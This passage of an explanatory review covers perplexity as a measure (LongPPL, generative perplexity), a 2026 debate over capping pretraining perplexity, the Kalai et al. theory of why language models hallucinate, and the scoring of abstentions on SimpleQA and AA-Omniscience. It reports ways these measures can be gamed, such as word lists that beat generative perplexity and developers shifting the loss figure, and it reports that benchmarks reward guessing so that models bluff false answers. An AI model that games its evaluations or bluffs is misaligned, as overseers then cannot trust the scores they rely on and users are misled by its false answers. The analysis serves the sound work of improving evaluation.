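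Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, blame the averaging and propose LongPPL, a perplexity computed only on key tokens. To find these, a reference model predicts each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which uses the method, describes two conditions. The full text must make the token clearly easier to predict, and the token must not remain hard to predict even then. Writing $\ell$ for a negative log-probability and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ for the thresholds,

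$$\mathcal{K} = \{\,t : \ell^{\,\text{short}}_t - \ell^{\,\text{full}}_t > \tau_1 \ \text{ and } \ \ell^{\,\text{full}}_t < \tau_2\,\}, \qquad \mathrm{LongPPL} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{K}} \ell_t\Bigr)$$

The reference model supplies the losses that define the set $\mathcal{K}$, and the model under test supplies the $\ell_t$ in the average.

The twenty-token sentence about a treaty discussed above had a perplexity of 1.13, although the model gave the year a probability of only 0.1. If the year had also appeared forty pages earlier, it would probably be the only key token, and the sentence's LongPPL would be 10.

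On LongEval, a test where the answer tokens are known, Fang and colleagues identified those tokens with up to 98.2% accuracy. LongPPL computed on ordinary text had a correlation of up to −0.96 with long-context benchmark scores.

LongPPL is a narrow remedy. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* excludes documents with fewer than ten key tokens, which often gave unstable values. LongPPL can also do worse than ordinary perplexity on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares ways of writing out reasoning, reports rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

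LongPPL is also limited by how it defines key tokens. A token counts as key when the preceding text helps to predict it, so LongPPL measures how well a model uses the text it has been given, which is much closer to faithfulness than to factuality. If a document never mentions the year of the treaty, the year is unlikely to be a key token, however important it is. Choosing better tokens also doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and confidence, because that trade-off arises even with a single yes-or-no answer, where there is no averaging within a text.

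### Nonsense with a good score

So far the models have all predicted text that somebody else wrote. Diffusion language models, which start from scrambled or masked text and refine many positions in parallel, are hard to compare this way because computing the exact probability that they would produce a given text is impractical. Researchers therefore let the model write and measure the output's perplexity under a second, fixed model, usually GPT-2 Large. This measure is called generative perplexity.

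Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what changes when the text comes from the model under test. Let $P$ be the source of the human text, $M$ the model under test and $R$ the fixed scorer. Leaving aside division by length, the expected log-perplexity in each case is

$$\text{human text: } H(P) + D(P\,\|\,M) \qquad\qquad \text{generated text: } H(M) + D(M\,\|\,R)$$

$H$ is entropy, the unpredictability of a source, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. $H(P)$ is the same for every model tested on the same human text, so the ranking depends only on how closely each model matches the source. $H(M)$, however, depends on the model, so a model can lower its generative perplexity by writing less varied text. The best possible score goes to a model that always writes the single text to which GPT-2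 assigns the highest probability, and a model that reproduced GPT-2's probabilities perfectly would score worse.

Researchers usually report the variety of tokens within each sample alongside the score, as a safeguard. Franca and Tong defeated this safeguard with four text generators that involve no training. One draws common tokens at random, another does the same for half the text and then repeats that half, and a third strings together frequent five-token phrases. The last, Periodic, outputs the most common tokens in order of frequency and starts over when the list ends. Its output is the same every time and begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of".

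On LM1B, a standard collection of news sentences, Periodic with 64 tokens had a generative perplexity of 29.4, lower than real text from the collection (56.9) and every diffusion model in the comparison. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, a 400-token version scored 19.6, better than the trained diffusion model Plaid (20.7) but worse than real text (17.1). Its samples also passed the variety check, each with more varied tokens than the real text.

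MAUVE, which compares a body of generated text with a body of human text, scored the 400-token list at 0.004, Plaid at 0.896 and real text at 1.000. Franca and Tong recommend several such comparisons along with measures of diversity, and add their own comparison based on how well a compressor fitted to one body of text can compress the other. These measures detect the word lists, but they measure resemblance to human writing rather than truth, so a fluent generator of false biographies could score well on all of them.

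### The yardstick debate of 2026

Perplexity can still help rank models. When models predict the same human text, a lower score means a closer match to the source of that text. In the parity experiment, this match tracked accuracy very closely on familiar lengths. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

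Pachocki based the November 2026 proposal on this record. In this view, most of what looks like separate abilities in modern AI comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of text, so better prediction is the progress to track. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures log-perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

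OpenAI's own curve shows how much the measure misses. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. Kaplan made this the first of three objections in the December reply from Anthropic, using the company's internal index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists these values:

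| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but ranks third, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before stopping o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

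Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Kaplan would track loss alongside other measures, including the capability of the finished model. Readers can't use Anthropic's published curve to tell which developer is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own code and only the slopes are comparable.

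Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a perplexity limit could be gamed. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, since giving zero probability to one token in the test text makes perplexity infinite. They still support limiting pre-training perplexity, preferably with a third party to judge compliance, and think that such a party could fairly easily build a shared test text.

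*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much models improve in ways that perplexity does not capture. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each underlying pretrained model on text newer than any of their training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear model to predict a general capability score from log-perplexity and release date. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in the score. At a fixed perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open models improved overall. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on web text or code, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve reflects only a growing emphasis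 on code. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

These comparisons are at best indirect evidence about factuality. Neither loss on code nor an index of general capability measures how often a model makes false statements, and even a model that predicts text very well generates some made-up facts.

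## Why a well-trained text predictor still invents facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on flawless text should still make errors like these, because they follow from learning to predict text well. The proof is in the final version of that work, the 2026 paper that divides plausible texts into valid texts and errors. Mistakes in the training data could also produce such answers.

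The claim that a well-trained text predictor still invents facts needs a proof, because some models never do. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only repeats texts from an error-free training set. The proof has to show why these models are poor predictors of text.

### From writing to judging

The proof compares writing valid text with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid. As before, $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid texts, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of errors and $\hat{p}$ the model. The training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. A coin toss decides each item in the judging test. On heads, the item is a text drawn from $p$, so its correct label is "valid". On tails, it is an error drawn from $\mathcal{E}$, with all errors equally likely.

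Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors. That threshold is what each error would receive if the model spread all its probability evenly over them. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") for the share of test items that this rule gets wrong, and $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of texts above the threshold. Theorem 1 is then

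$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The term $\delta$ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model's output falls in $\mathcal{T}$ with how often real text does, and anyone with samples of both can estimate it.

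In a simple example, the training distribution mentions 100 people equally often. The only possible texts are birthday statements, such as "Ana was born on 4 May", and "I don't know", which counts as valid. There are 101 valid texts and 100 × 364 = 36,400 errors. A model trained on 80 of the birthdays gives each of those true statements its correct probability of 1/100. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all 365 dates for the other 20 people, so each of those statements gets 1/36,500. This is just below the threshold, so the rule rejects all of them, including the 20 true ones. Valid texts make up half the test and the rule misclassifies a fifth of them, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 10%. The model and the real text both put 80% of their probability on the known birthdays, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 20% − 0.3% = 19.7%, and the actual rate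 is 19.9%.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately:

1. **Above the threshold**, the rule's mistakes are errors that it calls valid. Each makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The model's output therefore contains these errors at least twice as often as the test does.
2. **Below the threshold**, the rule's mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Twice their share of the test equals the share of real text that lies below the threshold. The model must put about the same amount of its own probability there, with a gap of $\delta$. Very little of that can go to valid texts, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest goes to errors.

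Adding the two parts gives the bound. Theorem 2 extends it to models that respond to prompts, where the ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. For a birthday question this is 2/364, since the right date and "I don't know" are both valid and the other 364 dates are wrong.

### Why a low loss keeps δ small

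The bound would be harmless if training left $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues show why it shouldn't. Multiply the probability of every text in $\mathcal{T}$ by a factor $s$, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one. The model's average loss on real text becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) + \log\bigl(1 - \hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) + s\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{T})\bigr) - p(\mathcal{T})\log s$$

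and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})$, which is $\delta$ apart from its sign. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, which seems a modest demand on a large model.

Perplexity is computed from this loss, so a lower loss means a better perplexity ranking. In the world of 100 people, suppose a second model states the 80 known birthdays as often as the first but outputs "I don't know" 19% of the time and guesses only 1% of the time, for an error rate of about 1%. Its average loss per statement is 6.38, compared with 5.79 for the first model, because real text states the other 20 birthdays and the second model gives them very little probability. Perplexity therefore ranks the first model higher, even though it makes twenty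 times as many errors.

Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, check the bound against models that never err. A perfect copy of $p$ has no miscalibration, but it also makes almost no mistakes in the judging test. A model that always says "I don't know" has a $\delta$ close to 1, since real text rarely consists of that phrase. A model that only repeats its training texts is also miscalibrated, but less so. Its $\delta$ is the share of real text that falls outside those training texts.

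A model can have a small $\delta$ without having learned the facts. For example, a model that assigns the same probability to every plausible text has a $\delta$ of zero but is wrong nearly all the time.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most where skill cannot help with the judging test. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already studied this case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where they separate systematic facts, which follow from rules (572 < 120523), from arbitrary ones, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. A model cannot work out an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training data, so the error rate depends on how many are missing.

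That quantity can be estimated from the training data alone, with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Take a sample of $N$ facts, set one aside and ask whether it appears among the others. It is new exactly when it occurs once in the whole sample. The fraction of the sample made up of facts that occur once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If fact $i$ has probability $q_i$, the expected values are

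$$\mathbb{E}[\text{fraction occurring once}] = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{unseen share}] = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N}$$

and they differ by at most $1/N$.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions. In their model, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training data sometimes give the answer and sometimes say "I don't know". A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples $N$. Theorem 3 holds for any learning method with a probability of at least 99%:

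$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The key step in Kalai and colleagues' proof is to treat the answers to the unseen questions as if they were drawn after training. This is equivalent because the training data contain no information about those answers. The judging rule can therefore do no better than a coin toss on these questions, so it misjudges half of the unseen share on average. The factor of 2 in Theorem 2 doubles this to the full unseen share.

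Suppose 20% of the birthday examples in the training data are singletons. With a billion examples and $\delta$ at zero, the exact lower bound on the pretrained model's error rate for birthdays is 20% − 0.5% − 0.5%, or about 19%. With a million examples, the last term grows to nearly 12 percentage points and the bound drops to under 8%. The usual summary, that the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, is therefore accurate only for very large collections.

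The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If 1,000 examples mention 200 people once each and 100 celebrities eight times each, the singleton rate is 20% even though two thirds of the people are singletons. The singletons only indicate how many other birthdays never appeared at all, and the theorem does not imply that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data, including those that appear once, and guesses on the rest. Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the lower bound is close to the best that a calibrated model can achieve.

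More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection grows, and that developers deliberately remove duplicates.

### Capitals, spelling, letters and citations

Most country capitals appear in the training data many times, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound gives no minimum error rate. In practice, models rarely get them wrong. Spelling is easy for a different reason. It follows patterns that a model can learn and use to reject a misspelled sentence it has never seen, whereas no pattern connects a person's name to a date.

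When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, even though letter counting follows a simple rule. They attribute the errors to a poor model, since the network receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

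The reduction also covers poor models, because a family of models that is bad at distinguishing valid text from invalid text must also be bad at generating valid text. An old trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is an extreme case. It uses only the words "out of" to continue both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it assigns the same probabilities to "her" and "his" in each. If both prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

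Language models also invent citations, which have embarrassed lawyers in court. Citations differ from birthdays because authors and publishers advertise their work, so a typical article appears on a personal page, in an index and in other articles' references. Kalai and Vempala conclude that citations should have a low singleton rate and that their theorem gives no reason for models to invent them. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since a network has to store many things besides titles.

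Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, work out what limited capacity would do. Suppose there are $Q$ possible questions with $K$ possible answers each, and a model sees the answers to $M$ of them but has only $B$ bits of memory. If the answers are random, then

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \frac{M}{Q}\,D^*\!\left(\frac{B}{M}\right) + \left(1-\frac{M}{Q}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

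where $D^*(r)$ is the smallest achievable error rate when each stored answer gets $r$ bits. The second term is guessing on unseen facts. The first is faulty recall of facts that the model did see. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes about 3.32 bits per fact. With half that memory, at least 26% of the seen answers come out wrong.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on made-up facts and varied the number of facts and how much of the network could change during training. The model made more errors on facts it had seen as the number of facts grew, and making more of the network trainable delayed this rise. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) calculates the least memory per fact that a model needs to tell random facts from non-facts at a given error level. Limited capacity is therefore a plausible cause of invented citations, but neither work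 tests it on citations.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the main test of the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. ("Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's word for a fact that appears once.) They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Under the theory, the error rate is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration. Miscalibration rose too, so a slope of one half is compatible with the theory, but that slope makes the monofact rate alone a poor numerical forecast of the error rate.

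They then tuned four small Transformers on invented biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated by repeating some examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut false output by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving without the repetition. This fits the theory, since the model became overconfident about some facts and less often generated those it had barely learned.

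The remedy looks fragile, though. In two GPT-2 models, which are decoder-only, repeating examples late increased false output, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect in any of the four models. The paper tested a theory by Kalai and Vempala, who also reviewed it for the journal. Kalai and colleagues later wrote that the paper "largely corroborates" their result.

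### Where the argument stops

The theorems apply to pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common conclusion that hallucination is unavoidable. A system that answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the system's calibration error $\delta$ is large, and further training can make a chatbot's $\delta$ large too. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues say that a finished assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense, and they attribute the remaining errors mainly to tests that reward guessing.

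"Calibrated" here refers to how often a model writes something, not how confident it is. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to Kalai and Vempala's argument on this point. To be right as often as possible, a model that is 60% confident in an answer should give that answer every time, not 60% of the time. The objection is sound, and it matters for facts a model has only partly learned. It makes little difference for a birthday that wasn't in the training data, because with 365 equally likely dates, always choosing the same one is wrong as often as choosing at random.

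Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, any model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones at a comparable rate, even if it gives up calibration. A model can avoid this completely only by never producing an unseen statement. They also point out that the framework's idea of truth is thin, since it counts as a fact anything the source of the training text might contain. Their experiment has the same weakness. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the rate of new sentences closely tracked the rate of "hallucinations", but they counted a sentence as a hallucination if judges did not accept it as a possible review.

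The original theory depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, observe that this leaves almost no room for a model to discover anything. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If each has an even chance of being true, a model that generates them would produce, on average, one discovery per hallucination. They trained models on materials science and genomics data with different monofact rates, and the models trained on more monofacts recovered more correct results published after their knowledge cutoffs. Monofacts, which predict hallucination in the original theory, thus also predict discovery, at least in fields that, unlike birthdays, have enough structure to support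 a good guess.

The theorems also assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect more errors when the assumption doesn't hold. In the world of 100 people, the first model is wrong about 20% of the time if users ask about everyone equally often, but more than 99% of the time if they ask only about the 20 people whose birthdays were missing from its training data. The singleton rate and the perplexity on the original text are the same in both cases.

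## Scoring short answers when a model may decline

Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that remain after further training mainly on tests that reward guessing. A test can avoid rewarding guesses only if it treats "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, two tests of short factual answers, both record abstentions separately. The counts must still be turned into a score, and three reasonable-looking error rates can rank the same three models in three different orders.

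### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 factual questions with short answers. One asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The grader, a language model, compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. (Some of the reference answers are wrong, which led to a corrected version called SimpleQA Verified.)

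Developers often report only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues show what this hides by comparing two small OpenAI models:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy o4-mini wins, although it makes nearly four times as many errors.

SimpleQA's designers suggested two single-number scores that take abstentions into account. One is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. With $c$ correct answers and $w$ wrong ones out of $N$ questions,

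$$F = \frac{2}{\frac{N}{c} + \frac{c+w}{c}} = \frac{2c}{N + c + w}$$

GPT-5-mini has an F-score of 23.4% and o4-mini has 20.9%, so their ranking reverses. But the F-score still rewards guesses that are probably wrong. Answering one more question with probability $q$ of being right adds $2q$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever $q$ is above $F/2$. For GPT-5-mini, a guess with a 12% chance of being right would raise the score on average.

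The other score gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of $L$ for an error:

$$S_L = \frac{c - Lw}{N}$$

With $L = 1$, GPT-5-mini scores −0.05 and o4-mini scores −0.56. This is the version that AA-Omniscience uses.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models from many developers, built AA-Omniscience to measure both what a model knows and whether it declines when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

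An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one source. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case from 2020, and it dropped a question about the exact day the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on leading models from several developers to make sure the final set was hard enough. The resulting error rates therefore describe performance on deliberately difficult questions and don't measure how often models make errors in everyday use.

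The model under test gets no documents or tools. The prompt asks for just the answer and says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades the response. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched human grades more closely than those of the three other models they tried.

Each answer receives one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model can't be certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. So does an "I don't know" followed by two candidate answers, even if one of them is right.

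Write $p$ for the number of partially correct answers and $a$ for the number of abstentions, so that $N = c + p + w + a$. Jackson and colleagues report three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{w + p + a}, \qquad \text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c - w}{N}$$

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. The denominator of the hallucination rate includes only questions the model did not answer correctly. The rate counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, whatever caused the error, but ignores false statements outside the short answer.

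When the test launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Together, these figures give an index of about −10. Among models with public weights, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

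A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a later version. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

### Three error rates for the same answers

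Three invented models show how much the denominator matters. None of them gives partially correct answers.

| Per 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 300 | 900 |
| Wrong | 400 | 70 | 95 |
| Declined | 100 | 630 | 5 |
| Errors over all questions | 40% | 7% | 9.5% |
| Errors over attempts | 44.4% | 18.9% | 9.5% |
| Errors over questions not answered correctly | 80% | 10% | 95% |
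| F-score | 52.6% | 43.8% | 90.2% |
| Net score | 10 | 23 | 80.5 |

Model C ranks second, first or last, depending on which rate is used. Its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is 95% because, of the 100 questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 95 instead of declining. This rate is easy to misread as the share of all its responses that are wrong, which is only 9.5%.

This rate can also rise when a model learns more, because the denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose Model B learns the answers to 600 of the 630 questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes. It now has 900 right, 70 wrong and 30 declined. It makes as many errors as before and answers three times as many questions correctly, but its hallucination rate has risen from 10% to 70%. Conversely, a model that can answer few questions can have a low rate. Before the latest revision of the test,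 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 1%. As Kalai and colleagues observe, it can be easier for a small model to identify the questions it can't answer. A model with no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

These rates suit different purposes. A reader deciding whether to believe a particular answer needs errors over attempts. An organisation that wants to estimate how many false answers a model will give to a fixed set of questions needs errors over all questions. Errors over questions not answered correctly measure a model's tendency to answer wrongly instead of declining, and are most useful for comparing models with similar knowledge.

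A published hallucination rate $H$ becomes informative once the accuracy $A$ is known too. Writing both as fractions,

$$\text{errors over all questions} = H(1 - A), \qquad \text{net score} = 100\,\bigl[A - H(1-A)\bigr]$$

For Model C this gives 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%.

### Results in late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions with version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores fell by two points on average. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's account of its methods, the new version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once.

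The table shows results on version 1.1. "Effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column and the accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 follow from the formulas above.

| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Errors over all questions |
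|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | second to Claude Fable 5.2 | 59% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2% |

The Gemini models' low rates reflect less bluffing rather than less knowledge, because these models also make far fewer errors over all questions. It is less clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had a lower rate of 50% at the same effort. If accuracy had risen from 62% to 68% between the two, errors over all questions would be 19% for both models, and the whole increase in the rate would come from the smaller denominator.

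Press reports are a poor guide to these numbers. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presents Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but Artificial Analysis ranks it second, behind Argon. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI edited its launch post for GPT-6 Astra hours after publishing it, lowering the model's "hallucination rate" from 4.2% to 2% and that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. These figures are so far apart that OpenAI and Artificial Analysis must be using the same term for different measures.

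Results also depend on the benchmark version. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% and a score of 42 for Argon on the original questions. On version 1.1, its hallucination rate is 4% and its score is 46, although most models scored lower on the new set.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing, and what a penalty changes

Let $q$ be the probability that a model's best answer to a question is right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, answering earns $q$ points on average and declining earns zero. Always answering therefore maximizes the expected score, even when the answer is a birthday picked at random with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response on any test that marks responses as simply right or wrong and counts abstentions as wrong, whatever probabilities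 the model assigns to the possible answers.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses a grader to score replies to real user requests out of ten. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

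An error penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, answering is worth $q - L(1-q)$ on average. This is better than the zero points for declining when

$$q - L(1-q) > 0 \iff q(1+L) > L \iff q > t, \qquad t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty the threshold $t$ is 0. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 raise it to 50%, 75% and 90%.

The model in the first section had 63 right answers, 7 wrong answers and 30 abstentions. Guessing instead of abstaining could give it 69 right and 31 wrong. With a penalty of 1, guessing lowers its score from 56 to 38. The two strategies tie at $L = 0.25$, where $t$ is 20%, which matches the share of those guesses that were right.

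A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. Suppose it gives 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ for declining and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1 - t$ gives 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, which is $-L$. The best strategy is therefore the same whether an error loses 3 points or declining earns 75% credit.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every purpose, and the choice of penalty can matter more than the difference between models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort and Gemini 4 Argon both have a net score of 46. Fable got 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while Argon got 48% right and about 2% wrong. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Fable would score about 2 and Argon about 42. With no penalty, Fable would lead by 20 points. Someone using the model to brainstorm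 would reasonably prefer Fable, while a pharmacist might prefer Argon because it gives fewer wrong answers.

### The open-rubric experiment

Traditionally, researchers apply the penalty after the model has answered, without stating it in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, test questions that state how errors and abstentions are scored. For a penalty of 1, the question would state that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. For ordinary accuracy, the question would state that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

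Their experiment asks which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method is a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees the question and both answers, and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

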